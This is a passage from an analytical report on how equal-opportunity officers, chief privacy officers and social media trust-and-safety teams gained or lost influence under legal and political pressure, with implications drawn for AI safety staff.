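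Specialists promoted equal-opportunity offices. In 1973 an article in the Harvard Business Review recommended putting the office outside the personnel department, "at the highest practicable level in the organization". Employers that belonged to a personnel association created equal-opportunity units at about 1.7 times the rate of others. Employers with a legal office created them at 7.5 times the rate of those without one before 1972, and at 2.7 times the rate from 1972 to 1980. This pattern is consistent with professionals spreading the idea, though these employers may already have been more concerned about discrimination.

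Dobbin and Sutton say that the specialists exaggerated the risk of lawsuits to win resources. An executive who cannot judge the law will find it hard to tell whether a warning is sound or exaggerated.

There is less evidence about what executives gave equal-opportunity officers in return. Federal rules on affirmative action plans required the officer in charge to have "authority, resources, support of and access to top management". Some companies tied senior managers' pay to their record on affirmative action. In the 1978 study, safety staff generally agreed that the 1970 act had raised their status and credibility within the company. This is the most direct evidence that a law empowered internal advocates, but it is the advocates' own opinion. None of these studies measured how often a specialist objected to a decision and won.

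### Reagan's cuts and the business case for diversity

Soon after taking office in 1981, President Ronald Reagan reduced enforcement of all these laws. His administration told the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission to bring fewer lawsuits and halved the staff of the agency that supervised affirmative action by federal contractors. If employers had kept specialists only because they feared the government, they would probably have stopped creating offices.

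Employers kept opening offices at about the same rate. The estimated rate for equal-opportunity offices fell from 6.8 to 4.6 times the earlier rate, but that drop could easily be due to chance. Few employers closed an office.

Kelly and Dobbin (1998), in *How Affirmative Action Became Diversity Management*, attribute this to the specialists' own efforts. Employers had hired them in the 1970s because enforcement was active and the law was unclear. By the 1980s they were a constituency inside the firm that wanted to keep its programmes, and they began to defend them as good management. They argued that a workforce with varied backgrounds would help a company design and sell its products.

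The change began before Reagan's election. In 1974 an article in the journal Personnel told executives that equal-opportunity law gave them a reason to build better personnel systems. By 1986 the National Association of Manufacturers was calling affirmative action a "business policy" that brought companies new ideas. When Reagan tried to end enforcement, many business leaders objected on similar grounds.

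Dobbin and Sutton think American managers were especially likely to adopt such arguments because Americans distrust government control of business. They found that an employer's characteristics became worse predictors of whether it would create an office. Across the four types of office linked to the new laws, 15 relationships between an employer characteristic and the creation of an office were statistically significant before the laws, six afterwards and one in 1981–85. They took this as a sign that employers of all kinds had come to see the offices as normal. But the last period covers only five years, which makes any relationship harder to detect.

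The offices may also have survived because the legal threat never ended. Employees could still sue under the 1964 act, and a later president could restore enforcement, so employing one or two officers was a cheap precaution. The study stops in 1985, too early to show the effects of a much longer period of weak enforcement.

Employers' conduct held up less well than the offices they had created. Dobbin and Sutton cite evidence that employers cut affirmative action programmes after supervision weakened, and that some raided their pension funds. Earlier research had found that Black employment grew faster at federal contractors than at other companies, but the economist Jonathan Leonard found that this advantage shrank from the early 1980s, especially for Black women.

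Critics complained that, under the new justification, trainers defined diversity so broadly that it covered parents and smokers, which drew attention away from the groups that civil rights law protects. Defending a programme as profitable also leaves it vulnerable to evidence that it isn't.

### When courts accept the procedure

Edelman's main objection is that employers helped decide what the law meant. In a 1999 article, Edelman and two colleagues studied firms' internal grievance procedures for complaints of discrimination. Employers came to believe that such a procedure would protect them from liability, whether or not it reduced discrimination. Some courts then accepted the procedure as evidence of a reasonable effort to comply, as Talking About Organizations describes, although other courts still held the employer liable.

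The argument that unclear law empowers equal-opportunity officers can fail if a court accepts a firm's procedure as compliance. Executives who fear a lawsuit hire an officer and get a policy that satisfies the judge. They then have no legal reason to let the officer change who gets promoted, and an officer who presses for more can no longer tell them that the company is in legal danger.

Formal promotion systems may be an example. Dobbin, Sutton and colleagues concluded in *Equal Opportunity Law and the Construction of Internal Labor Markets* (1993) that equal-opportunity law led these systems to spread. Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly later found in *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (2006) that each additional formal personnel policy, such as a written promotion ladder, was followed by slightly lower odds that a manager was Black.

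### Which programmes changed who became a manager

Kalev and colleagues studied 708 private workplaces using data from 1971 to 2002. They combined each workplace's annual reports to the government on its employees' race and sex with a survey of when it had adopted any of seven kinds of programme. They mainly compared each workplace with itself over time, which removes the effect of lasting differences between employers.

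The table shows how the odds of a manager belonging to each group changed after a workplace adopted a programme. Odds are the share of managers in the group divided by the share outside it. A dash means no statistically significant change.

| Programme | White women | Black women | Black men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative action plan | +9% | – | +4% |
| Diversity committee | +19% | +27% | +12% |
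| Full-time diversity staff | +11% | +13% | +14% |
| Diversity training | – | −7% | – |
| Rating managers on diversity | +6% | – | −8% |
| Networking programme | +8% | – | −9% |
| Mentoring programme | – | +24% | – |

The broadest gains followed programmes that made a particular person or group responsible for progress. This is good evidence that specialists can change conduct and that their offices are not always symbolic. But the gains were small in absolute terms. Full-time staff raised Black men's average share of managers from 2.1 percent to 2.4 percent, and the data could not show whether anyone reached the senior ranks.

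Employers did not favour the programmes that worked best. By 2002, 39 percent of the workplaces had diversity training, while only 11 percent had full-time diversity staff. In *How Firms Turn Middle Managers into Diversity Leaders*, a later study of more than 800 firms, Kalev and Dobbin found that "paper" policies often had adverse effects, while task forces and recruitment programmes led by managers did much better. In *Authentic Compliance with a Symbolic Legal Standard?*, Plitmann describes the apparent failure of diversity programmes as a central finding of the field.

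The results for specialist staff may also have another explanation. Executives may hire a diversity officer because they have just decided to promote more women and Black employees, in which case some of the change would have happened anyway. Kalev and colleagues found little sign of changes that began two or three years before each programme, but they could not observe executives' intentions. An earlier study by Edelman and Stephen Petterson found that equal-opportunity departments had no direct effect on diversity and helped only by expanding recruitment.

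Outside enforcement still mattered after employers set up their programmes. A discrimination lawsuit was followed by a 15 percent rise in the odds that a manager was a white woman, and by rises of 3 to 5 percent for Black men and women. A government review of a contractor's compliance was followed by rises of about 8 percent for white women and Black men. Holding a federal contract, with its affirmative action duties, produced no such gains on its own. But diversity training worked better at contractors, where it was followed by gains for white women and Black men, than at other workplaces, where it was followed by losses for white and Black women. Kalev and colleagues suggest that contractors took their programmes more seriously because regulators might examine them and because contractors usually had someone in charge of compliance.

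## Chief privacy officers and unclear privacy law

Between the mid-1990s and 2012, many large American companies went from neglecting privacy to employing chief privacy officers, although Congress passed no general privacy law. A chief privacy officer is the executive in charge of how a company collects, uses and protects personal information.

In 1994 the management scholar H. Jeff Smith published a study of seven American companies. *Designing Without Privacy* (Waldman, 2018) reports that few of them paid any attention to privacy and none spent much on it. Some had no privacy policy and others ignored theirs. Smith thought the law was too vague to make companies act, and recommended stricter rules like Europe's. Vague law alone therefore cannot explain why privacy officers later gained power, just as it cannot explain the rise of equal-opportunity officers.

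### Interviews with privacy chiefs

Bamberger and Mulligan, in *Privacy on the Books and on the Ground* (2011), reported the first study since Smith's of how companies managed privacy. They interviewed chief privacy officers at nine companies (the number is from Mondaq's *Minding the Gap*). They chose the officers by asking academics, lawyers, regulators, campaigners, consultants and journalists who led the field. Each interview lasted about two hours. Bamberger and Mulligan also read organisation charts and training materials, and spoke to managers and engineers who carried out the policies.

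The researchers wanted to find the practices that other companies copied, and did not expect the privacy officers' answers to apply to companies in general. Nearly all the officers worked for large firms, which have more to lose from a bad reputation.

The officers described their work similarly. They treated privacy statutes as a minimum, and one said that "the law in privacy will only get you so far." Many decisions concerned new products that no statute covered, such as services that were useful because customers shared data. The officers said they tried to work out what customers would expect and avoid surprising them. Several equated privacy with trust. Privacy chiefs have reason to stress trust over fear of a lawsuit when talking to a law professor, but these officers also spoke openly about the outside pressures that had made their jobs important.

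### The Federal Trade Commission, data breaches and scandals

The Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, can act against "unfair or deceptive" business practices, and the law lets the commission decide what those words cover. In 1995 it began holding workshops on consumer protection online, and it later brought cases against companies that broke their own privacy promises. Over time it also pursued practices it considered unfair, even when the company had told customers something about them.

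A company could therefore no longer protect itself just by publishing a long privacy notice. It had to guess how the commission would judge a product unlike any in the commission's earlier cases. Privacy officers followed the commission's cases, staff reports and guidelines for clues, and one described this as an "extra layer" on top of strict compliance. Waldman notes that some officers owed their jobs to commission actions against their employers.

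State laws added a different kind of pressure. By the time of the study, 45 states required companies to tell people when a security failure had exposed their data. Lapses that outsiders would never have noticed became news, and boards, shareholders and insurers started asking about them. Vague law was only part of what worried executives, because even when these fairly precise laws made it clear that they had to disclose a breach, they could not predict how customers or the press would react.

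Campaigners raised concerns at the commission's workshops, in front of reporters and congressional staff, and filed complaints asking the commission to investigate companies.

In an interview with the privacy scholar Daniel Solove, Bamberger and Mulligan used Yahoo as an example of the effect of a scandal. In 2004 Yahoo gave the Chinese government information that identified the journalist Shi Tao, who went to prison. Lawsuits and a hostile congressional hearing followed. Yahoo gave its privacy staff more power and money and set up a human rights programme. Several years later, in a secret American court, it fought the National Security Agency's demands for customer data. Bamberger and Mulligan point out that the law had not changed between the two cases. But Yahoo had a court to appeal to in the second case, so the two decisions are hard to compare.

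### What privacy chiefs gained

The American officers were part of senior management and could raise privacy with the board. Their superiors often wanted a good privacy programme but didn't know what it should contain. One officer's bosses said, "you tell us what that means." This fits the premise, from the study of equal-opportunity officers, that executives defer to specialists when they don't know how to avoid a sanction.

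The officers spent about half their time with people outside the company, including regulators, campaigners and privacy officers at other firms. This gave them knowledge that nobody else in the company had.

They also placed staff in the departments that designed and sold products. One company had 20 people working only on privacy and 300 more who handled it within their business units. Some of these employees spotted problems and referred them to experts, while more senior ones wrote policies. At one firm, projects had to pass privacy "checkpoints". The officers wanted the heads of business units to be responsible for the results, and one officer could send in auditors if the reports were bad.

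Chief privacy officers had limited power. One said that a request for $500,000 to research a single privacy question would fail because so few colleagues understood the subject. Officers in this position borrowed ideas from richer companies, such as Microsoft and Procter & Gamble, and cited them when arguing for changes at their own companies. Companies shared this information freely because they did not see privacy as something to compete on.

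Bamberger and Mulligan's evidence is strongest on the officers' rank, staff and access. They did not count how often an officer changed or delayed a product, or how often one objected and was overruled.

### Five countries

Bamberger and Mulligan, in *Privacy in Europe* (2013), compared these American companies with leading firms in Germany, France and Spain. Their 2015 book, *Privacy on the Ground*, added the United Kingdom and drew on more than 100 interviews. They found the strongest practices in both Germany, which has some of the world's strictest privacy law, and the United States, which is known for weak law.

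| Country | Rules and regulators | Privacy chiefs at leading firms |
|---|---|---|
| United States | A broad ban on unfair and deceptive practices, plus laws for particular sectors | Senior, with staff in business units |
| Germany | A general law that needs interpretation, and regulators who mostly advise | Senior, with regular access to the board |
| France | Detailed registration requirements | Lower in rank, with support that varied between firms |
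| Spain | Detailed requirements and well-publicised fines | Mostly legal staff, with little contact with business units |
| United Kingdom | The same European directive, with more reliance on self-regulation | From lower levels of management |

French and Spanish firms concentrated on paperwork, such as registering databases and recording customers' consent. Their officers often said that full compliance was impossible however hard they tried, while German officers were confident that they complied. A French officer who knew all these systems thought the Germans used "compliance" to mean running a good compliance programme, while the others relied more on completing formalities.

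### Ambiguity and other explanations

Like Dobbin and Sutton in their work on equal-opportunity officers, Bamberger and Mulligan attribute much of the difference to ambiguity in the law. They argue that when a regulator spells out each requirement, the expertise stays with the regulator.

Germany does not fit this pattern neatly. Its law was more detailed than the Federal Trade Commission's mandate, and it required most companies with ten or more employees handling personal data by computer to appoint a data protection officer. The officer reported directly to top management, and the company could not punish the officer for using their professional judgement. The German officers valued these precise rules, and one said that regulation "really helped us".

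The legal requirement alone had not given German officers much power, however. Germany passed its first national data protection law in 1977, yet the officers described their influence as recent. One estimated that more than half of companies still had no internal officer, because the authorities rarely checked and the fines were small. Some companies instead hired an outside officer whose contract they could cancel.

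German privacy officers gained money and authority after data breaches and scandals, especially at the companies involved. This comparison over time is better evidence than the comparison between countries, because the national culture and the duty to appoint an officer stayed the same. It suggests that exposure to outsiders mattered more than ambiguity in the law, although it relies on the officers' own recollections.

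German officers also had allies inside the company. Works councils, which represent employees, have a legal say in how an employer monitors its staff, and employees have representatives on company boards. News of a breach spread quickly through the councils, and they pressed for better practices. American campaign groups applied similar pressure from outside. French officers reported no consistent pressure of this kind. Spanish unions and consumer groups used breaches against companies, but mostly to win fines or pursue other grievances, and the companies responded by being more careful with their paperwork.

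The United Kingdom is another problem for the argument about ambiguity. It relied on self-regulation more than France or Spain did, but its privacy chiefs also came from lower management, so flexible rules evidently do not guarantee that executives will listen to a specialist.

Professional networks explain some of the similarity between Germany and the United States. German officers modelled their role on American privacy chiefs, whom they knew through professional associations, so the two countries are not independent tests of the theory. But French and Spanish officers also belonged to such networks and cited the same American model with less success, so networks do not explain the differences between the countries well.

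Experts named the companies as leaders, so the sample probably made practices look better than average in all five countries. This alone would not explain why German leaders came out ahead of French ones, unless the experts had different standards in each country. Five countries with so many differences between them are too few to show how much each factor contributed.

### What engineers said

A privacy chief may have the board's attention and still have little effect on products. To test this, Waldman interviewed nearly 80 engineers, programmers and designers from companies ranging from start-ups to Google and Facebook, as well as 14 lawyers at private firms, over 16 months in 2016 and 2017. The 2018 article used the interviews with people who worked or had worked in high technology.

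Most of the engineers had a much narrower idea of privacy than the privacy chiefs did. Many thought it meant telling users what would happen to their data, and others confused it with encryption. A former LinkedIn engineer said that everyone thought about privacy but nobody had "a clear idea of what it means". Few engineers remembered meeting one-on-one with a privacy specialist or a lawyer to discuss their work. Teams made up only of engineers settled privacy questions as they came up, and many engineers thought such questions were outside their job.

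Waldman gives examples of products that fit this account. Snapchat attracted users by promising that their pictures and videos would disappear, but until October 2013 it stored videos in an unprotected part of the recipient's phone, where the recipient could find and keep them. The first version of Pokémon Go gave its developer full access to the Google accounts of players who signed in through Google, which the developer called a mistake.

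These interviews do not refute Bamberger and Mulligan, who chose companies for their reputations. Waldman found many interviewees through their friends and colleagues or at conferences, and did not claim that they were typical. Some may have worked for companies that Bamberger and Mulligan would not have picked. Still, the engineers' accounts show why a privacy chief's description of a programme is weak evidence of what happens in design meetings. In *Privacy Law in Practice*, Gulati-Gilbert and Weitzner reached a similar conclusion from ten interviews with privacy experts, who described conflicting incentives inside their organisations and difficulty interpreting the law.

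Waldman also blamed ambiguous law for part of the problem. A vague duty may help a chief privacy officer, but engineers cannot build a product to meet it until someone turns it into specific instructions, and at many companies nobody seems to have done so. Waldman found that companies that had faced strong regulatory action were better at building privacy into their designs, which supports the view that enforcement matters.

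In later work, Waldman applied Edelman's theory of symbolic compliance to privacy. Companies hire lawyers, consultants and software firms to produce policies, assessments and records that lower their legal risk but leave their use of data largely unchanged. On this account, a growing privacy profession could be a sign that companies have become better at documenting what they do.

### Mandatory officers since 2018

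The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect in May 2018, extended something like the German model to every member state. Public bodies must appoint a data protection officer, and so must companies whose main business involves large-scale monitoring of people or large amounts of sensitive data. The officer reports to the highest level of management, takes no instructions on how to do the job, and cannot be dismissed for doing it. Fines can reach 4 percent of a company's worldwide revenue. Before the regulation took effect, Bamberger and Mulligan cited an estimate that Europe would need 20,000 new privacy officers within three years.

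The regulation requires these officers, but their influence varies. European data protection authorities surveyed them jointly in 2023. Most officers said that they had the skills they needed and that nobody told them how to do their work. The authorities also found that some officers had too few resources, conflicting duties or no regular contact with top management. Some employers had not appointed an officer, as in Germany before 2018. The survey relied heavily on what officers and their employers reported, and it could not show whether personal data was any safer.

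In the United States, the chief privacy officer's job has grown as privacy law has developed. When Karen Zacharia took the role at Verizon in 2011, her work included routine matters such as telling customers about password resets, according to Stanford Law School's *Chief Privacy Officers*. The work became more complicated as companies collected more data and governments introduced stricter rules. The main professional association for privacy had more than 12,000 members in 2013 and claimed 25,000 a few years later.

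Despite that growth, some organisations are scaling back their traditional privacy functions and moving the resources elsewhere, according to *The Chief Privacy Officer's New Priorities*, by the executive search firm Spencer Stuart. Privacy chiefs are taking on broader issues, including AI. Keith Enright, who was Google's chief privacy officer for 13 years, now helps lead a law firm's AI practice.

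Under Bamberger and Mulligan's theory, one possible reason for the cuts is that companies need fewer senior people to interpret privacy law as it becomes more detailed. Executives may also be less afraid of enforcement, or consider AI more urgent.

### When other advocates could gain the same power

Chief privacy officers gained influence where an agency could punish conduct that no specific rule described. Internal advocates in other fields would benefit from a similar agency, because executives could not dismiss their warnings just because a bill was unlikely to pass. The Federal Trade Commission could already fill that role for AI safety pledges if it chose to bring cases.

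Privacy officers gained leverage partly because breach-notification laws made companies tell outsiders about failures. A company that finds a dangerous ability in an unreleased AI model may be able to keep the discovery to itself. Rules that require companies to report serious incidents, like California's, could give safety staff some of the same leverage. Their effect would depend on whether the reports reached people who could respond, such as insurers, customers or employees.

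Competition could make the privacy officer model harder to transfer to AI companies. Privacy officers helped each other because their companies did not compete on privacy. An AI company that spends another month on safety tests may lose its lead over a rival, so executives have more reason to refuse when safety staff ask for the time, and competitors have less reason to share what they know.

Advocates also need contact with the people who build the product while it can still be changed. This may be easier for AI safety researchers than for privacy lawyers, since many of the researchers work directly on the models. Protection against dismissal would help researchers object, but the German officers had that protection and still only gave advice. One said the business was "relatively free" to decide against their recommendations.

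## The growth and shrinking of social media trust-and-safety teams

Social media companies employ trust-and-safety teams to set rules for what users may post and to find and remove posts that break them. The teams grew quickly after 2016 and began to shrink in late 2022. In early 2023, after the first cuts, congressional investigators began demanding records from companies they suspected of moderating too much.

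### What the teams do

Software now finds most of the posts that platforms remove. *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* (Elton, 2026) reports that TikTok took down more than 188 million videos in the second quarter of 2026 and used automated detection for more than 97 percent of them. Human moderators deal with what the software misses. Lynda Ouazar, a former TikTok moderator, told Elton that this included pornography, terrorism, child sexual exploitation and self-harm.

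Other staff write the rules, advise on languages and local politics, or specialise in dangers such as child grooming. Engineers build the detection tools. According to Facebook's *Our Progress Addressing Challenges and Innovating Responsibly* (2021), the company had safety staff inside its product teams and put products through an "Integrity Review" to anticipate abuse.

Only some trust-and-safety staff are internal advocates. A specialist who reviews a new product may ask for changes or a delay, while a moderator who applies fixed rules to hundreds of posts a day usually has no say in those rules. Companies' staffing figures combine the two groups, so they are a poor guide to how much influence the advocates had.

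### Growth from 2016 to 2021

Facebook (2021) reported that 10,000 people worked on its safety and security in 2016. By September 2021 there were 40,000, and the company had spent more than $13 billion on the work since the 2016 election, according to Wagner's (2021) *Facebook says it has spent $13 billion on safety and security efforts*. That was about 4 percent of its revenue over the period. The 40,000 included outside contractors who moderated content, according to Arise TV's *Facebook Spent $13bn on Safety And Security Since 2016*. Facebook's user base grew by only about half in those years, so user growth cannot explain most of the increase in staffing.

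Political pressure fits the timing of the teams' growth better. In the autumn of 2017, congressional committees questioned Facebook, Google and Twitter about Russian interference in the 2016 election. Facebook told them it would double its safety and security staff of 10,000 by the end of 2018. Germany had just passed a law allowing fines of up to €50 million for platforms that failed to remove illegal posts quickly. Britain proposed its own rules in 2019 and published a draft bill in 2021, and the European Commission proposed the Digital Services Act in December 2020.

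Advertisers also pressed Facebook to act on hate speech, and in July 2020 more than 1,000 of them stopped buying advertisements there in protest. Facebook already had about 35,000 safety and security workers by then, so the boycott came too late to cause most of the growth.

The extra staff did not necessarily gain a say in how the products worked. Facebook published its 2021 figures a week after the Wall Street Journal began reporting on documents that Frances Haugen, a former product manager, had copied. Some of the documents described changes that Facebook's own researchers had proposed and senior managers had rejected or weakened.

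### The cuts after 2022

Elon Musk bought Twitter, now called X, in October 2022 and laid off about half its employees a week later. The best figures on its safety staff come from Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, which used its legal powers to demand them. X had cut its trust-and-safety staff by 30 percent worldwide, its safety engineers by 80 percent and the moderators it employed directly by 52 percent, according to ZDNET's *Australia slams Twitter (now X) for 80% cut in trust and safety*. X also told eSafety that it had no full-time staff working only on hateful conduct, although a broader team covered the subject, according to eSafety's *Key Findings Basic Online Safety Expectations* (2024).

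Meta, Facebook's parent company, announced 21,000 job cuts across its business in November 2022 and March 2023. These cuts are hard to find in its published safety figures. Meta's *Preventing election interference*, a later, undated page, still gives a total of about 40,000 people and now puts spending since 2016 above $20 billion.

In January 2025 Meta ended its third-party fact-checking programme in the United States, which paid independent organisations to check popular claims. It replaced the programme with notes written by users and relaxed its rules on subjects such as immigration and gender. The fact-checkers were not Meta employees, so this was more a change in practice than a staff cut. Larger staff cuts followed at Meta and TikTok in 2025 and 2026.

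| Date | Company | Cut |
|---|---|---|
| From October 2022 | Twitter/X | 30% of trust-and-safety staff |
| November 2022 and March 2023 | Meta | 21,000 jobs across the company |
| Summer 2025 | TikTok | About 300 moderation jobs in London, 300 in the Netherlands and 150 in Germany |
| Spring 2026 | Meta | About 8,000 jobs across the company, or 10% |
| July 2026 | TikTok | 667 planned in Ireland (40% of its staff there), mostly in trust and safety |
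| August 2026 | TikTok | 250 jobs in Nashville, including moderation staff |

The TikTok figures for Europe come from *TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa* ("TikTok and Meta dismantle their moderation teams in Europe"; Israel, 2026), and those for Nashville from *TikTok shutters Nashville office, lays off 250 employees* (Hutchinson, 2026). Meta's 2026 total comes from *Fear and anger brew inside Meta amid AI frenzy* (The Straits Times, 2026). APC's *Meta's AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia*, written for a digital rights group, reports that the cuts reached Meta's integrity teams.

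### Why the companies cut

Regulation was advancing in Europe when the first cuts came, so a weaker regulatory threat does not explain them well. The Digital Services Act entered into force in November 2022, less than two weeks after Twitter's mass layoff, and Britain's Online Safety Bill was moving through Parliament. In the United States, however, Congress had never come close to requiring more moderation, and became even less likely to when Republicans won the House that month.

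American politicians also began to threaten the companies for moderating too much. In February 2023 the House Judiciary Committee subpoenaed Meta and four other technology companies for their communications with the government about moderation. Twitter and Meta had already made their first cuts, so the subpoenas cannot have caused those cuts.

This opposite threat fits Meta's decision on fact-checking much better. Meta announced the decision two weeks before Donald Trump returned to office, and it applied only to the United States. In a book published a few months earlier, Trump had written that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, would spend life in prison for any illegal interference in the 2024 election. When a reporter asked whether Meta was responding to such threats, Trump said, "Probably." Zuckerberg said that the fact-checkers had been too politically biased and that the election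 felt like a cultural turning point, and both his explanation and Trump's may be true.

Falling revenue is a good explanation for Meta's layoffs in 2022. Its revenue fell year over year in each of the last three quarters of 2022, and it cut staff in many departments. But revenue had reached new records by 2025, so falling revenue cannot explain the end of fact-checking or the cuts of 2026. At Twitter, cause and effect are hard to separate. Musk blamed the layoffs on lost advertising, but some advertisers had left because they expected him to moderate less.

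Musk's convictions clearly mattered at Twitter, though the staffing figures do not prove it. In April 2023 he told the BBC that the whole company had shrunk from just under 8,000 employees to about 1,500, so safety engineers lost their jobs at about the same rate as everyone else. Total trust-and-safety staff fell by only 30 percent because the total includes outside contractors, whom X cut much less. There is better evidence in the fact that Twitter disbanded its Trust and Safety Council in December 2022, which saved almost no money because the council consisted of outside groups that gave advice without pay.

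By 2026 the companies gave automation as a fifth reason. Hutchinson (2026) reported in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* that Meta said AI already did half of its content review, and that the company planned to replace 90 percent of its review staff with AI. Automation fits the recent cuts at Meta and TikTok, which affected both American and European staff. It also makes the companies' motives harder to judge, because a company under less pressure to moderate well can more easily risk relying on software.

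### What European and British law required

If companies had built these teams in response to the threat of law, enacted law might have protected them. The Digital Services Act has applied to the largest platforms since August 2023. Peers (2026) explains in *Digital Services Act* that these platforms must assess and reduce the risks their services create, undergo independent audits and set up independent compliance bodies. The head of compliance reports directly to the company's management body and cannot be dismissed without its approval. Fines can reach 6 percent of worldwide turnover. Since August 2026 the rules for the largest services have also covered ChatGPT, which the European Commission classed as a search engine.

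Britain's Online Safety Act became law in October 2023, and its main duties took effect in 2025. Platforms must assess the risk of illegal content and protect children from harmful material. Under codes from Ofcom, the communications regulator, they should also name a senior person accountable for this work. The maximum fine is 10 percent of worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater.

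Neither law sets a minimum number of moderators, and neither prevented the cuts. TikTok announced its Irish layoffs in July 2026 while the European Commission was investigating it, and that month the Commission accused it of failing to protect minors. The jobs at risk included those of staff who wrote rules for Europe, the Middle East and Latin America, so the layoffs threatened expertise that was relied on well beyond the European Union.

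Both laws had more effect on what companies did. The first European fine, €120 million against X, came in December 2025, two years after the Commission opened its case. The decision concerned a misleading verification badge, researchers' access to data and a register of advertisements, not the size of X's moderation teams. X appealed. In 2026 the Commission fined the online marketplace Temu €200 million and its competitor AliExpress a record €550 million (Stan, *AliExpress fine*, 2026). In October it accepted Temu's plan to study the limits of its moderation and measure whether its safeguards work (The Brussels Times, *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law*, 2026).

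The Commission has also started to question the quality of the risk assessments. It called Meta's assessment concerning children under 13 "incomplete and arbitrary", according to *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement* (Sarah K, 2026), written for a campaign group. Since a generic document no longer satisfies the regulator, specialists who know a platform's real dangers may gain influence, as American privacy officers did when a published notice stopped being enough.

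On December 3, 2026, Meta accepted binding commitments to simplify its reporting tools and give users more ways to challenge moderation decisions, according to Euronews' *Meta must make it easier to report illegal content under EU rules* (2026). The same day, the European Commission provisionally found that Meta had failed to protect users from scam advertisements, a risk that had stayed largely unchanged through four annual assessments. The remedies proposed in the Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) include "adequate training and resources" for human reviewers, which comes close to asking Meta to spend more on the people it has been replacing.

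British enforcement began with smaller companies. By October 2026 Ofcom had issued 31 fines totalling more than £7 million to 11 providers, but only two had paid, for a total of £135,000. Griffiths (2026), Ofcom's head of online safety, explained in *Online Safety Act*, a letter to a parliamentary committee, that most of these companies were overseas and that fines would be easier to collect from larger ones. Some companies changed their conduct anyway. When Ofcom (2026) announced a £730,000 fine against a pornography site in September, it said the site had introduced age checks. X now sends Ofcom quarterly reports on how it handles complaints about hate and terrorist content.

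Discussing the size of penalties with the committee, Griffiths said that "it brings this into people's eyeline in the executive suites". The theory of internal advocates would predict this, but it is a regulator's impression. Nobody outside the companies can tell whether their European safety staff win more arguments than they did before the laws, or how much deeper the cuts would have been without the laws.

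### The case for smaller teams

Critics think trust-and-safety teams deserved to shrink because they suppressed lawful speech, and there are good examples of this. In October 2020 Twitter blocked links to a New York Post article about the contents of a laptop belonging to Joe Biden's son. In early 2021 Facebook removed claims that the virus behind COVID-19 was man-made, then allowed them again a few months later. In a 2024 letter to Congress, Zuckerberg wrote that Biden administration officials had repeatedly pressed Meta to remove posts about COVID-19, including humour and satire.

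The American constitution bars the government from ordering the removal of most lawful speech, but an official can press a company to remove it voluntarily. If the company agrees, its trust-and-safety team carries out a policy that no American legislature could lawfully have passed. This is a serious objection both to regulatory threats and to the teams.

Cutting the teams has not clearly fixed the problem. According to *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré, 2026), Meta employees said in November 2026 that the new AI systems often took down posts they should have left alone, and that users found it harder to correct mistakes. Meta replied that in its tests the systems made 13 percent fewer mistakes than people. The Center for Countering Digital Hate reported large increases in racist and anti-gay slurs on X after Musk's takeover. Most slurs are lawful in the United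 States, so critics of moderation could see the increase as a tolerable consequence of free speech.

The same critics now see AI safety staff as a repeat of the pattern. *The Emerging AI Safety Blob*, published in September 2026 by the Foundation for Freedom Online, which campaigns against online censorship, described a cycle in which AI companies pay for evaluations, safety organisations publicise alarming results, and the resulting fear gives evaluators more power. The group also pointed to people who had moved between the two fields, including one who proposed limits on Trump's Facebook posts in 2021 and later advised an OpenAI programme on public participation in AI rules.

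The comparison is reasonable for staff who decide how a chatbot should handle disputed political questions, because their decisions can influence what millions of people read. It is much weaker for staff who test whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon. The foundation also objects to an evaluator's chief executive for supporting open borders, but that doesn't affect whether the evaluations are accurate. The foundation has a stronger concern that people who define a danger may profit from policing it, which public test methods would partly address.

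### Threats against the staff themselves

Political threats can also target safety staff personally. Yoel Roth, who led trust and safety at Twitter until November 2022, told a House committee in February 2023 that he had to leave his home because of threats that followed Elon Musk's public attacks on him.

The Trump administration later made trust-and-safety work a possible ground for refusing a visa. On December 2, 2025, the State Department told consular officers to look for applicants who had been "responsible for, or complicit in, censorship" of protected speech in the United States (WBHM, *State Department to deny visas to fact checkers and others, citing 'censorship'*). These instructions covered H-1B visas, which technology companies use to hire skilled foreigners. According to Fox News' *State Department reportedly orders visa denials*, the instructions told officers to check the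 CVs and LinkedIn profiles of applicants and accompanying relatives for work in content moderation, fact-checking, compliance or online safety. The Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, called the policy unconstitutional in *New Trump Administration Visa Vetting Policy Targeting Online Trust and Safety Workers* (2025).

A threat to penalize a company can make its safety specialists more valuable, because they know how to avoid the penalty. A visa refusal punishes the specialist, and the company cannot prevent it by changing its policies. Someone hired in Dublin to help a company comply with European law could lose the chance of a job in California because of that work. Even if visa officers refuse few applicants, ambitious employees may avoid safety work or leave it off their CVs, and managers may hesitate to hire people whose past jobs could cause trouble.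 Subpoenas can similarly discourage employees from putting objections in writing if they expect investigators to read internal messages.

Frontier AI companies also recruit many of their researchers from abroad. If officials came to see AI safety work as censorship, as the Foundation for Freedom Online does, they could use the same visa powers against those researchers without a new law.

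## What becomes of voluntary rules when the threat passes

A firm that adopts a voluntary rule to avoid a law keeps paying for the rule after legislators lose interest. In the earlier example, a firm facing a 15 percent chance of a law accepted restraint that cost it 11. If the chance later fell to 5 percent, the firm could safely do nothing and save the 11. In the model, firms cannot reverse their restraint, but a real firm can easily drop a promise about how it handles data.

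Competition also pushes companies to abandon the rule, because a rival that drops it can charge less or move faster. Reporters and legislators who might have noticed turn to other subjects. The executives who made the promise eventually leave, and their successors may see it only as an expense. Héritier and Eckert found that only a weak threat remained once the European plastics and paper industries had avoided legislation.

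### Repeal, rewording, non-performance and departure

Some industries repeal their rules openly. In 1997, while the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was examining their business, 14 companies that sold information for identifying or locating people, including Equifax and LexisNexis, formed the Individual Reference Services Group. The group closed in September 2001, saying that a new financial privacy law had made its rules unnecessary. *Many Failures* (Gellman and Dixon, 2011), a history of American privacy self-regulation, called this a pretext, because the law covered financial institutions and not these companies. It cites reports from the time that members no longer felt threatened and did not want to pay for the group. The explanation had some basis, though, because FTC rules under that law limited the personal details that credit bureaus could sell to such companies.

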